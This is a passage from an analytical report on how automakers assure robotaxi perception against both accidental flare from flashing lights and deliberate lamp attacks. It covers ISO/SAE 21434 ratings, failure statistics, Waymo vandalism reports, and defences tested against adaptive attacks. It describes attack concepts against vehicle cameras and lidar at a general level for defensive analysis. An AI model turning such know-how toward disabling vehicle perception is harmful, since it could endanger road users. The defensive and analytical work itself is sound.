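The other two approaches in ISO's annex rely on the attack vector, meaning where the attacker has to be. In the simpler one, network attacks have high feasibility, adjacent attacks medium, local attacks low and physical attacks very low. This order makes sense for computers, since someone who can attack over the internet doesn't have to go near the car.

The lamp does not fit these categories well because the attacker has to be on the street but never touches the vehicle or joins a network. If an engineer calls the attack physical because it happens in the physical world, its feasibility is very low and its risk value is 2. If another engineer calls it adjacent, its feasibility is medium and its risk value is 4, although neither engineer has learned anything about the detector.

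The remaining approach uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used way of scoring software flaws. It multiplies four numbers, for attack vector, attack complexity, required privileges and user interaction, by a constant:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Breier and Hou show that this formula gives every physical attack a very low rating, whether the attack is easy or nearly impossible. V is 0.20 for a physical vector, and the other three values are at most 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. The highest possible result is therefore about 0.91, and any result up to 1.05 counts as very low.

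They are concerned with hardware attacks, such as reading secret keys through a port left open on a control unit, but the problem is at least as bad for the lamp. An attacker needs time and access to open a control unit but can put a lamp on a pavement in a minute, and an engineer who classifies the lamp attack as physical cannot rate it above very low. A company that uses one of these approaches would do better to rate the lamp by attack potential.

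### Ratings that change with the analyst and over time

Attack potential avoids that ceiling but leaves much more to judgement. Breier and Hou rated an attack in which an electromagnetic pulse disrupts a processor's check of its own software. They gave it 27 points for the first attacker, which means very low feasibility. The score is 11 (high) for a later attacker who owns a unit of the same type, 15 (medium) for a workshop employee and 21 (low) for a stranger with brief access to the car. The same attack on the same hardware can therefore receive any of the four ratings, depending on which attacker the analyst assumes and what is already public.

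The lamp's rating is also sensitive in this way. If an analyst thinks the first attacker needs one month instead of six, the elapsed-time score drops from 17 to 4, the total falls from 27 to 14, and the feasibility rises from very low to medium. Different analysts could also score the window of opportunity anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on whether they picture a resident who can try every night or someone targeting a particular vehicle on a particular trip.

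Breier and Hou review earlier complaints about the method. Greiner and colleagues, who work in the industry, reported inconsistent results that often did not match reality, and found that analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently. Schröder and Breier studied attacks on machine-learning models for automated driving and concluded that a single value can't express the attacker's effort. That seems right for the lamp, because finding a good pattern may take months of expert work, while using it takes one evening.

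Evaluators of smart cards rate the effort to discover an attack separately from the effort to repeat it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. Breier and Hou propose that engineers normally rate the effort to repeat an attack, because cars can stay in service for well over a decade and attack methods become public in that time. They also assume that a design does not resist an attack until there is evidence that it does. An engineer would then need test results, rather than a belief that the detector is probably good enough, to rate the lamp "very low". This is stricter than the standard requires, but it would prevent engineers from ending the analysis on an optimistic guess.

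Publishing an attack can also make an old rating wrong. ISO calls for monitoring after the vehicle is on the road, partly because new attack technologies appear. If someone put a working flash pattern and instructions online, the engineers would have to rate the lamp again even though nothing in the vehicle had changed.

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, show how much inside knowledge can affect a rating. Their simulated attacker has already broken into the vehicle's network and falsifies one measurement, the car's sideways position in its lane. The attacker learns from recorded data how that measurement normally behaves, then adds a small, gradually growing error. The steering corrects for an offset that isn't there. The car drifted about 1.25 metres from its intended path, although there were only 0.9 metres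 between the lane's centre and its edge. None of the seven monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of the samples during the attack.

An attacker who had the car's confidential design data did practically the same damage. That attack scored 21 points (low feasibility), while the one based on recordings scored 8 (high feasibility) because it needed less time, less expertise and no secret information. A TARA limited to the insider attack would have understated the risk. Engineers could also understate the risk from the lamp if they assumed that an attacker needed their detector's code, since a pattern found on a public detector may also work on theirs.

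ud din and Ahmed's other criticism is that the risk value ignores whether the vehicle notices an attack. Their nearly invisible attack got a 5, but so did cruder ones that set off alarms most of the time. They propose this formula:

R = 1 + I × F × E

I and F are the numerical values for impact and feasibility. E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag. For a severe impact and high feasibility, I × F is 4. The stealthy attack has an E of about 0.98 and keeps a risk value of 4.9. An attack that replays old measurements has an E of 0.21, so its risk value drops to about 1.8.

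For the lamp, E would represent how often the vehicle fails to recognise that flare has made its camera unreliable. If a monitor flagged 60% of the affected frames, the risk value would fall from 5 to 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. That reduction overstates the monitor's benefit if the vehicle can't use the warning. In ud din and Ahmed's simulation, the replay attack pushed the car more than 20 metres off its path despite the alarms. A flare alarm three metres from the parked car would be just as useless. An attacker might also find a pattern that triggers the monitor less often.

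### The forthcoming ISO/SAE PAS 8475

ISO and SAE International are preparing more guidance in ISO/SAE PAS 8475. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, but it has taken longer. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, lists a draft dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou describe the document as still under publication.

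One of its two subjects is the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which determines how thoroughly engineers do their security work. ISO/SAE 21434 already has four levels in an annex. According to GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025), the draft reduces them to three, called basic, intermediate and advanced. Engineers assign a level to each cybersecurity goal, and Wooderson explains that they base it on the impact rating and the attack vector. This could bring back the problem of classifying the lamp, because the existing annex gives a physical attack the lowest level available for its impact. An engineer who calls the lamp physical would then also have grounds for checking the defence less thoroughly.

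The other subject, targeted attack feasibility, is more promising for the lamp attack. It is the feasibility rating that engineers want an attack to have after they apply their controls. A manufacturer could tell its detector supplier that the lamp attack currently has high feasibility and that the improved product must reduce it to low. On the point scale, an attacker would then need at least 20 points instead of 5.

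This gives the two companies a common target, but the supplier still has to demonstrate that it has met that target. Wooderson describes the existing verification and validation requirements as very high-level. A companion report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, is meant to add guidance on them. The working group plans both that report and the part of PAS 8475 on targeted feasibility as informative text, so neither will be binding.

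### Published analyses that include or omit the environment

It is hard to find out how manufacturers treat the lamp because they rarely publish their analyses. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, attributes this mainly to fear of helping attackers or competitors. Most public examples come from academic work, and they differ in how they treat such attacks. Czekster's history of the field includes TARA+, a 2019 method for automated driving that accounts for changes to infrastructure. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, count the camera's input as an attack surface, along with the data and the model. Their survey covers roadside LEDs that make stripes appear to a camera but not to people, and a round mirror that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign so that a classifier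 read it as 80.

Pavlitska and colleagues come closest to a TARA of the dark street. Their threats include a sticker that makes a network detect an empty road where there is a vehicle. They rate its impact as high and its feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close. Together, these ratings give a high risk. The attack-vector approach would probably have given a very low feasibility rating. All the ratings are their own judgements, which they acknowledge are subjective.

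They also include flickering lights, but for a different reason than PaniCar does. In their scenario, the rapid changes slow the perception software, so the vehicle reacts late. They rate the risk as medium and recommend a faster model and better scheduling. Neither measure would address flare, because a faster detector would still miss the parked car. A manufacturer that found "flickering lights" already in its TARA could easily believe it had dealt with the lamp.

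Pavlitska and colleagues mention two earlier studies. Ghosh and colleagues applied a TARA to vehicle perception in 2023 and included manipulated traffic signs. Grosse and Alahi assessed the exposure and severity of attacks on driving AI in 2024 but did not complete a full TARA.

Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, take the opposite approach. They look for flaws in Autoware, an open-source driving system, by tracing how outside data reaches decisions that matter for safety. Their attacker can feed a forged sensor stream into the software. They exclude changes crafted to fool learned perception models and attacks that require physical access to the vehicle, its sensors or its environment, such as shining a light at the camera.

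This is a sensible limit for a study of programming errors. One of the data flows the study lists runs from a camera image through a detection program to a list of objects, and the lamp attack exploits the same route. The study found 2,274 checks on data in Autoware, most of which test whether a value lies within a range or above a threshold. An image full of flare is still valid data, so checks of this sort would probably not reject it. If a manufacturer adopted the same scope for its whole TARA, it could examine every line of code along that route without ever having to rate the lamp attack.

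## Evidence against chance and evidence against an opponent

Suppose a manufacturer's robotaxis have driven 300,000 hours in SOTIF testing without once failing to brake for a stationary vehicle in the lane. This record is good evidence about the risk from chance encounters with police cars and shop signs. Reusing it in the security file would save a lot of money, but it is very weak evidence about the risk from a person who deliberately uses a lamp to cause a failure, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

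### How often a vehicle fails by chance

The accidental failure rate depends on which conditions a vehicle meets and how well it copes with each one. Let *r*ᵢ be the number of times per hour that it meets condition *i*, and *p*ᵢ the chance that it fails on each of those occasions. The total number of failures per hour is then

λ = *r*₁*p*₁ + *r*₂*p*₂ + *r*₃*p*₃ + …

Darkness with a police light counts as one condition and darkness without it as another, so that no failure counts twice.

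No manufacturer can calculate every term in the sum, because there are conditions it has never thought of. It can still estimate the total by driving in ordinary traffic and counting failures. The main advantage of road testing is that vehicles encounter each condition, including those nobody has listed, about as often as they will in service.

A count of zero doesn't mean that the rate is zero. To see how high it could be, divide a test of *N* hours into a very large number *m* of equal intervals. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of one in any interval is about λ*N*/*m*, and the chance of getting through all the intervals without one is (1 − λ*N*/*m*)ᵐ. As *m* grows, this approaches e^(−λ*N*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a test without failures would have only a 5% chance:

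e^(−λ*N*) = 0.05, so λ*N* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/*N*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300,000 failure-free hours, it gives an upper bound of one failure per 100,000 hours. To support a claim of one per million hours, the vehicles would have to drive three million hours without a failure.

The bound also assumes that test conditions match those in service. Testers who drove only by day would never encounter police lights in the dark, so their 300,000 hours would not support any claim about driving at night.

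An attacker breaks this assumption because he can create a condition instead of waiting for traffic to supply it. He will prefer the condition with the highest *p*ᵢ among those within his reach. That value matters for the attack, rather than the weighted average of the *p*ᵢ that the manufacturer measured.

The road test does put some limit on each *p*ᵢ. No single term can exceed the total, so *r*ᵢ*p*ᵢ ≤ 3/*N*, and therefore

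*p*ᵢ ≤ 3/(*N* × *r*ᵢ)

Here *N* × *r*ᵢ is the expected number of times the test vehicles meet the condition. If that number is 6,000 for police lights beside stationary vehicles, the chance of failing on each such occasion is at most about 1 in 2,000. If it is 0.003 for some odd flash pattern, the formula gives a limit of 1,000. A probability can't exceed 1, so the road test gives no information about that pattern.

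### A pattern that hardly ever occurs

The numbers in this example are invented. They describe a robotaxi's encounters with stationary vehicles in its lane, sorted by the light beside them.

| Light beside the stationary vehicle | Encounters per million hours | Chance of failing to brake | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 2,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.2 |
| Police light | 20,000 | 0.00001 | 0.2 |
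| Strobing shop sign | 5,000 | 0.00002 | 0.1 |
| Pattern X in full darkness | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Total | | | 0.504 |

Pattern X is by far the most dangerous light in the table, but it causes less than 1% of the accidental failures. The test vehicles had about a 0.3% chance of encountering it in 300,000 hours. An engineer with a limited budget would rightly work on the police lights first.

Now suppose that the manufacturer has 1,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day. Together they drive 3.65 million hours a year and fail to brake by chance about 1.8 times. Someone discovers pattern X and sets up a lamp on ten evenings in the year, each time with one robotaxi approaching a badly parked car. The expected number of failures on those evenings is 10 × 0.4 = 4. Pattern X now causes more than two-thirds of all failures, although the vehicles have not changed.

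The fleet's average rises to 1.6 failures per million hours. If the acceptance criterion allows ten per million, the fleet still meets it comfortably.

Testing flash patterns instead of driving hours doesn't solve the manufacturer's problem. Suppose a programmable lamp can produce 10,000 patterns, and engineers try 300 of them at random without finding one that hides the car. The rule of three works for trials as well as hours, so they can say that no more than about 1% of the patterns are dangerous. That is reassuring for lights that vehicles meet by accident, but it still allows about 100 dangerous patterns, and an attacker needs only one. He also doesn't have to search at random, because he can keep adjusting the patterns that lower a public detector's score most.

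### One street, one detector and the next pattern

The ten evenings could all be on the same street. With pattern X, the chance that at least one of the first five robotaxis fails is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. People who live on that street would notice the failures, even though the fleet-wide rate per million hours would hardly change.

The vehicles also share their software, so every robotaxi with the same detector has the same weakness to the same light. Human drivers' lapses of attention are separate, so if one driver overlooks a parked car, the next may well see it. Many robotaxis have already failed together by accident. According to BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026), a power cut in December 2025 put out the city's traffic signals and left a large number of Waymo's vehicles disabled in the streets at once. They stopped instead of crashing,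 but a safety record based on individual vehicles would have been a poor guide to the risk of so many failing at the same time.

After a repair, an attacker can also look for a pattern that still works. If the attacker finds one, it can make the repaired vehicles fail even if they have passed police cars safely for months.

### What people have actually done to robotaxis

A sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still doubt that it matters, because attacks with light are rare, perhaps non-existent outside research, and a person who wants to cause a crash has easier ways to do it. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for this doubt. Many published attacks assume that the attacker knows the internals of the victim's model, and attacks that don't need this knowledge are usually weaker. Weather, lighting and sensor noise also make laboratory results hard to reproduce on the street.

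The reports collected here of deliberate interference with automated vehicles all concern Waymo, and much of the interference is obstruction. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) describes people standing in front of a robotaxi to stop a friend from leaving, or putting a traffic cone on its hood to make it freeze. Waymo told the newspaper that more serious confrontations were "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips.

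The most persistent case is in Denver, where one man stops his Toyota in front of Waymo's vehicles, surrounds them with cones and throws eggs at them. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that a company investigator counted about 30 incidents and that Waymo wanted charges in seven. A prosecutor called it a civil matter because the eggs did no damage. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, from November 2026, adds that the incidents began after the service started in September and that Waymo has just over 100 vehicles there.

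Other people have set out to damage the vehicles. The San Francisco Standard reports that Waymo sued a man it accused of slashing tyres on 19 of its vehicles over three days in June 2024. Somebody had set one on fire in San Francisco's Chinatown that February, and police arrested a 14-year-old, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing 17 Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco's Tenderloin*. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that prosecutors allege a man dived onto a hood and placed a cone on the vehicle's sensors. International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* describes a man in Los Angeles who climbed onto a Waymo's roof in July 2026 and tore out components while shouting at the sensor there. Neither of these last two reports suggests that the man wanted the vehicle to hit anything.

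A smaller group of incidents threatened people. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man who punched the windows of a robotaxi for six minutes while shouting at the three people inside. The vehicle did not drive off while he stood close to it. World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗* describes two men who stopped a robotaxi at 3:30 a.m. by grabbing its front bumper, then smashed the windscreen with sticks in front of a passenger who thought they would kill him. Waymo has alleged in court that a driver deliberately rammed one of its vehicles twice with his Tesla. Attack of the Fanboy, citing The New York Times, reports that people in several cities have thrown rocks at Waymos or tried to run them off the road.

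None of these reports involves light aimed at a camera, but that doesn't prove nobody has tried it. Smashed windscreens and egg are easy to recognise as deliberate, whereas a crash caused with a lamp might look like an ordinary perception failure, especially if the attacker removed the lamp afterwards. The reports do support the sceptic's point that people who want to interfere with a robotaxi usually choose methods that take no skill.

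It is less helpful to the sceptic in other respects. Many of these people rely on a predictable reaction. They know, without having read any research, that a robotaxi will stay where it is while a person or a cone is in front of it. If a simple way to make the vehicle miss a car became equally well known, the need for skill would no longer hold people back. Denver also shows that one person can quickly change a rate in a way that no count of earlier incidents could have predicted. In August there were no driverless rides in the city, and by the end of November one man accounted for about 30 incidents in a fleet of little more than 100 vehicles.

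The consequences also differ. A robotaxi that stops for a cone is behaving as designed, even if that leaves a frightened passenger trapped inside, whereas one that misses a parked car keeps going. So the sceptic has a good argument for spending less on defending against the lamp than on protecting passengers during an assault, but not for treating 300,000 hours of ordinary traffic as evidence that the lamp won't work.

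### Testing a fix against someone who knows it

To find out whether a repair for police lights also stops an attacker, someone has to attack the repaired system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker is allowed to adapt to the change.

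The same paper recommends running many attacks and counting only the most effective one for each image. Suppose pattern A hides the car on half of the streets in a test and pattern B hides it on the other half. Each pattern has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who chooses the right pattern for each street succeeds every time.

Showing that a defence resists a downloaded collection of known attacks isn't enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that researchers tuned existing attacks to existing defences, so those attacks may well perform badly against a new defence even if it is no stronger. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 published defences they examined, even though the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and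 they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

That work concerns adversarial inputs in general, where the attacker may be able to alter every pixel. An attacker with a lamp has far less control, so a defence against lamps might hold up better than those 13 did, but it would need the same kind of test to show this.

### Caracetamol and flare removal

Feldman and colleagues built Caracetamol, a countermeasure to PaniCar. A neural network, the denoiser, removes the flare from each frame. A copy of the vehicle's detector, retrained on night pictures with artificial beacons, then looks for cars in the cleaned frame. The original detector still processes the original frame, so that the vehicle doesn't lose anything it would have detected before, and a last step combines the two sets of results.

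The denoiser and the retrained detectors were tested on YouTube footage of real emergency vehicles. The table compares each original detector with its retrained copy run on denoised frames.

| | YOLOv3 before | YOLOv3 after | Faster R-CNN before | Faster R-CNN after | SSD before | SSD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 51% | 100% | 71% | 95% | 47% | 56% |
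| Scores above 0.8 | 24% | 7% | 28% | 61% | 23% | 21% |

For YOLOv3 at a threshold of 0.5, this is an excellent result. It required both retraining and the denoiser, because retraining alone raised the average only to 0.54 and the denoiser alone lowered it slightly. Faster R-CNN reached 0.80 through retraining alone. The YOLOv3 result may not hold at a higher threshold, since the last row of the table shows that the model lost most of its very high scores. None of the measures counts false detections, which combining two detectors could add.

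The system is fast enough to be practical. The denoiser and retrained YOLOv3 together processed 38 frames per second on one graphics card and 50 on another, and the Faster R-CNN version processed 27 and 33. These timings exclude the original detector, which would have to run alongside, and carmakers use different processors.

The four existing flare-removal methods tested did much worse. HTNN, ILFR, Flare7K and Flare7K++ all aim to make a picture look better, but this did not make detection easier. Faster R-CNN's best average after flare removal was 0.59, lower than the 0.63 it achieved without treatment. YOLOv3's best was 0.51, against 0.50 untreated. Three of the methods also took between 70 and 167 milliseconds per frame on the older card, compared with five for Caracetamol's denoiser. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves only 33 milliseconds per frame for all processing, including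 detection.

These results are promising SOTIF evidence for two of the three detectors. They are incomplete as security evidence because Feldman and colleagues report no adaptive attack on Caracetamol or on the flare-removal methods. An attacker who can choose another flash pattern, lamp position or colour doesn't need to alter separate pixels, which weakens their argument that adversarial perturbations can't be applied to emergency lighting in the physical world. The beacons drawn for retraining were red or blue, so an attacker might begin with white or green. Other researchers have used projectors and infrared light to cast computed patterns onto signs. It is unknown whether any of these methods would defeat Caracetamol.

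*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) proposes scoring defences separately on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and use of resources. Caracetamol has measurements for real-time capability and some for use of resources, but only the argument about emergency lighting for adaptability.

### Defences for stop signs and OpenPilot

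Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested defences on detecting stop signs with YOLOv8 and on estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead with the neural network from OpenPilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system that Comma.ai sells. The attacks altered digital images rather than using lights in a street.

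In the distance task, testing the undefended network with random noise alone would have suggested that it was robust. When the vehicle ahead was within 20 metres, random noise on its image made the network overestimate the distance by 0.3 metres on average. Auto-PGD, an attack that adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the error, made it overestimate by 34 metres.

The next table gives the average error in metres under Auto-PGD with each defence. A positive number means the vehicle ahead seems farther away than it is, and a negative number means it seems closer.

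| Defence | Vehicle within 20 m | Vehicle at 60 to 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 |
| Blurring the image slightly | 25.6 | 2.2 |
| Reducing the precision of pixel values | 28.9 | 0.9 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 | −21.3 |
| Retraining on a mixture of attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model | 5.0 | −3.8 |

Random resizing works well close up but makes distant vehicles seem more than 20 metres nearer than they are, which could cause false braking. The retrained network looks like the best compromise in the table, but with random noise instead of an attack, it placed vehicles 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close. The fix for the attack had created a serious error in a condition closer to ordinary driving, so SOTIF engineers would need to see that result before anyone released the software. The diffusion model, a type of image generator,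 takes one to two seconds per image, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres.

In tests on stop signs, training a detector on one attack made it worse at resisting another. Chen and colleagues retrained YOLOv8 on images altered by RP₂, a method that computes stickers for signs, and then tested it with the simple gradient attack. It scored 41% on a standard measure of detection accuracy, compared with 73% for the undefended detector under the same attack. Retraining on a mixture of attacks avoided most of this loss. A fourth defence, contrastive learning, which trains a network to treat altered views of one picture alike, brought only modest gains.

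The paper uses strong attacks but doesn't report an adaptive one. Chen and colleagues tested the retrained models on altered images that they had prepared in advance, and they don't describe computing new attacks against each finished defence. The figures therefore measure how well each defence copes with these existing attacks. An attacker who had the retrained detector might do better, though the paper gives no way to estimate by how much.

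### Radar and lidar as a second opinion

Using radar to confirm stationary objects has come up several times as a remedy for the perception failures that police lights cause. Zhang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which sensor fusion made systems more robust against attacks on a single sensor. Fusion therefore looks like the best candidate for protecting against both accidental failures and deliberate attacks.

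Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five algorithms that combine camera and radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. They altered the data from one sensor at a time in recorded drives, using eight kinds of change to the camera image and three to the radar data. Moderate changes to the image severely degraded the results, while changes to the radar data had much smaller effects. The algorithms rely heavily on the dense camera image and use the sparse radar points as a supplement, often after filtering them. Such an algorithm might therefore fail to detect the parked car even though the radar has registered it.

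The study tested the camera with several kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens, so it doesn't measure the effects of flare. The simulated attacker applied preset disturbances without adapting them to the algorithm, and never disturbed both sensors at once. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers estimate each sensor's reliability separately, check whether the sensors agree, and let the vehicle fall back on the healthy one. A rule such as "brake if the radar alone reports a stationary object in the lane" would follow that advice, but it would cause more false braking.

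For cameras combined with lidar, researchers have designed attacks with fusion in mind, and several of them worked:

- *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) presents a way to attack such systems through the camera alone, although lidar is normally the more important sensor for locating objects in three dimensions.
- *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) did the reverse. A few tens of false lidar points near a real object compromised every class of perception system tested, including five fusion models, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the software.
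- *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a single object that attacks camera, lidar and radar at once.

Fusion can also introduce new weaknesses, because the software has to match data from different sensors in space and time. The same survey reports an attack in which delaying the lidar by one frame cut the accuracy of 3D detection by 88.5%.

None of these attacks uses a flashing lamp, and most require more than a lamp bought online. Adding radar may well make an attack take considerably more effort, which would lower its feasibility rating. But the manufacturer has to show this for its own fusion software, against an attacker who knows about the radar.

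### Evidence for both files, and evidence for one

Some of the manufacturer's evidence concerns only how the vehicle reacts to a given light. A track test in which the robotaxi stops beside pattern 3 in full darkness is valid no matter who switches the pattern on, so both teams can use it. Other evidence concerns how often a light appears, or how hard someone would have to work to find a worse one.

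| Evidence | SOTIF file | Security file |
|---|---|---|
| Track tests with a given light, distance and darkness | Yes | Yes |
| Simulation of how a missed detection affects braking | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for new errors that a fix introduces | Yes | Yes, to show that the defence is usable |
| Counts of how often vehicles pass police lights and strobing signs | Yes | No |
| Hours in traffic without a failure | Yes | No |
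| Search for the worst light by people who know the defence | Useful for finding new triggering conditions | Yes |
| Record of the time, skill and equipment the search took | No | Yes |
| Reports of late braking from vehicles in service | Yes | Yes, with a check for signs of interference |

The manufacturer could produce the missing security evidence for the lamp by giving two experts the finished detector, a programmable lamp and three months. The experts would use recordings to search for lamp patterns that hide the car from the detector, try the most effective ones on a closed track with the complete vehicle, and report the worst result and the effort it took. If they found a pattern that hid the car on 40% of approaches, it would not matter that thousands of others were harmless.

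If they found nothing, they could say that two people of known skill, with full knowledge of the defence, had tried for three months and failed. The security engineers could use this to justify a lower feasibility rating. It would not prove that the vehicle was safe from lamps, because an attacker with more time or a better idea might still succeed.

The two kinds of evidence also age differently. If the vehicles stay the same for a year and pass thousands of police cars without trouble, the SOTIF evidence becomes stronger, but somebody may have published a better way to find patterns since the experts searched. If the supplier retrains the detector, the engineers have to repeat the track tests for both files, and the experts have to search again.

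## One assurance process, two, or two with a shared interface

A manufacturer has to decide who is responsible for each piece of this evidence. It can give all of it to the SOTIF team, leave everything about attackers to a separate security team, or run two teams that exchange results at agreed stages. Schwarzl, Marko and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Safety and security co-engineering for highly automated vehicles* that the industry had no well-defined, officially accepted way to combine safety and security work. Each arrangement has serious supporters, but the robotaxi could still hit the parked car under any of them.

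### Extending SOTIF to cover attacks

Shimizu and colleagues showed that engineers can apply the SOTIF improvement cycle to sensor attacks. Yan and Yin want SOTIF engineers to consider robustness against attacks when they design the system and monitor it on the road, and when it learns from new data.

In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) cover both accidents and attacks with a single requirement. It limits the whole system's worst-case error, which can come from weather, lighting or an adversarial attack. It is one of 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles that they drafted at the car supplier ZF, the German information security office BSI and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. They derived it from a recommendation in ISO 26262, so they are extending safety work in general rather than SOTIF alone.

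The best argument for a single process is that the vehicle must detect the parked car and stop, whoever owns the lamp. One team would already have the recordings, the simulator and the test track, and if it found a dangerous flash pattern, it could start on a fix without first deciding who might use the pattern. A worst-case requirement also deals with a weakness of ordinary SOTIF work, where a very rare pattern adds almost nothing to the risk. For example, a requirement to stop five metres short under the worst light applies however rare that light is.

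But someone has to find the worst lighting conditions, and Alagarswamy and colleagues themselves class this requirement as complex to apply, with major work needed to make it concrete for each use. They tried three of their 50 requirements in an audit of traffic-sign recognition software, which is a much smaller task than auditing a robotaxi on a dark street.

Under a single assurance process, one team might retrain the detector on police beacons, test it with all 14 PaniCar patterns, record the worst result, and then mark both "police light" and "hostile light" as solved. The team would be assuming that no attacker could produce a worse light than those it tested, and that a fix for glare also protects against attack. It could avoid this mistake by hiring people to attack the finished detector, but it would then be running a security process, even if it didn't call it one.

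### Leaving attacks to a separate security process

ISO's scope wording favours separate safety and security assurance, and engineers often follow it. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, who search for triggering conditions by adding one at a time, leave external threats to ISO/SAE 21434. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, includes physical attacks on automated vehicles in its work on AI and cybersecurity, with an attack on traffic-sign recognition as an example. It recommends systematic security validation of AI models and data.

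There are good reasons to keep the two processes separate. People who are good at estimating how often a beacon appears in traffic may be poor at designing one that disrupts perception more. A security team can also keep a pattern that causes failures secret, whereas a SOTIF analysis sheet may pass through the hands of suppliers and test contractors. And funding for work on the lamp doesn't have to depend on a list sorted by exposure, where the lamp would always rank below rain and low sun.

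The danger is that neither the SOTIF team nor the security team takes responsibility for a finding. Suppose a track tester trying different settings on a programmable beacon finds that a slow double flash stops the vehicle from detecting a parked car. She reports it to the SOTIF team, which checks the beacons that local emergency services use, finds nothing similar and writes "deliberate interference, see security". The security analyst finds no network, forged message or compromised control unit involved, and writes "perception performance, see SOTIF". Each team can defend its answer under its own rules, but the detection failure remains unresolved.

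Separate teams can also undo each other's work without noticing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart that sometimes judged a stationary object to be too close and braked unnecessarily. A single brake signal made it stop completely. They proposed having the cart react only after several brake signals in a row.

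That is a sensible fix for false stops. But a flashing light that keeps interrupting the detections might prevent the run of signals from ever being long enough, which is how the tracker in the invented street-scene example lost the parked car. Bloomfield and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. A security engineer would want to review this kind of fix before release, but in a company with two isolated teams she probably wouldn't see it.

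### Eight points of exchange

Skoglund and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for two processes with a shared interface. They combine ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 into one safety process and keep cybersecurity separate. Their unified chart follows the V-model, with design stages down the left side and the matching tests up the right. At eight points, engineers compare three documents, one from each safety standard and one from the cybersecurity standard, and remove any contradictions.

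The last column below applies the chart to the dark street and is not part of it.

| Point | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 | A question about the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the function | Item definition | Functional description | Item definition | Do all three allow for flashing lights, and for people who misuse them? |
| 2. Set the goals | Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Validation target | Cybersecurity goals | Do the teams agree on how severe the collision would be? |
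| 3. Choose the architecture | Functional safety concept | System design and architecture | Cybersecurity concept | What does the vehicle do when its camera is unreliable? |
| 4. Design the system | Technical safety concept | Analysis of triggering events | Refined cybersecurity specification | Which flash patterns hide the car? |
| 5–7. Verify the components, their integration and the functions | Integration and test strategy | Test plan, then system test specification | Integration and verification specification | Can one session on the track serve both teams? |
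| 8. Validate the system | Safety validation specification | Validation test parameters | Validation specification | Has anyone tested lights that an opponent chose? |

Skoglund and colleagues consider eight points the minimum, because otherwise a contradiction can go unnoticed or surface so late that it forces an expensive redesign. They assign malicious misuse to security, and performance limits and non-malicious misuse to safety. Using the lamp maliciously exploits a performance limit, so it concerns both, and the fourth point matters most for it. At that point, the tester's double flash should appear in both the safety and the security documents.

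However, it may not get there. The teams exchange test plans but not test reports, because Skoglund and colleagues assume any contradiction in the results will go back to a design stage for analysis. This works only if somebody recognises the double flash as a contradiction. The chart also stops before the vehicle goes on sale, so it provides no way for the teams to pass each other reports from the road.

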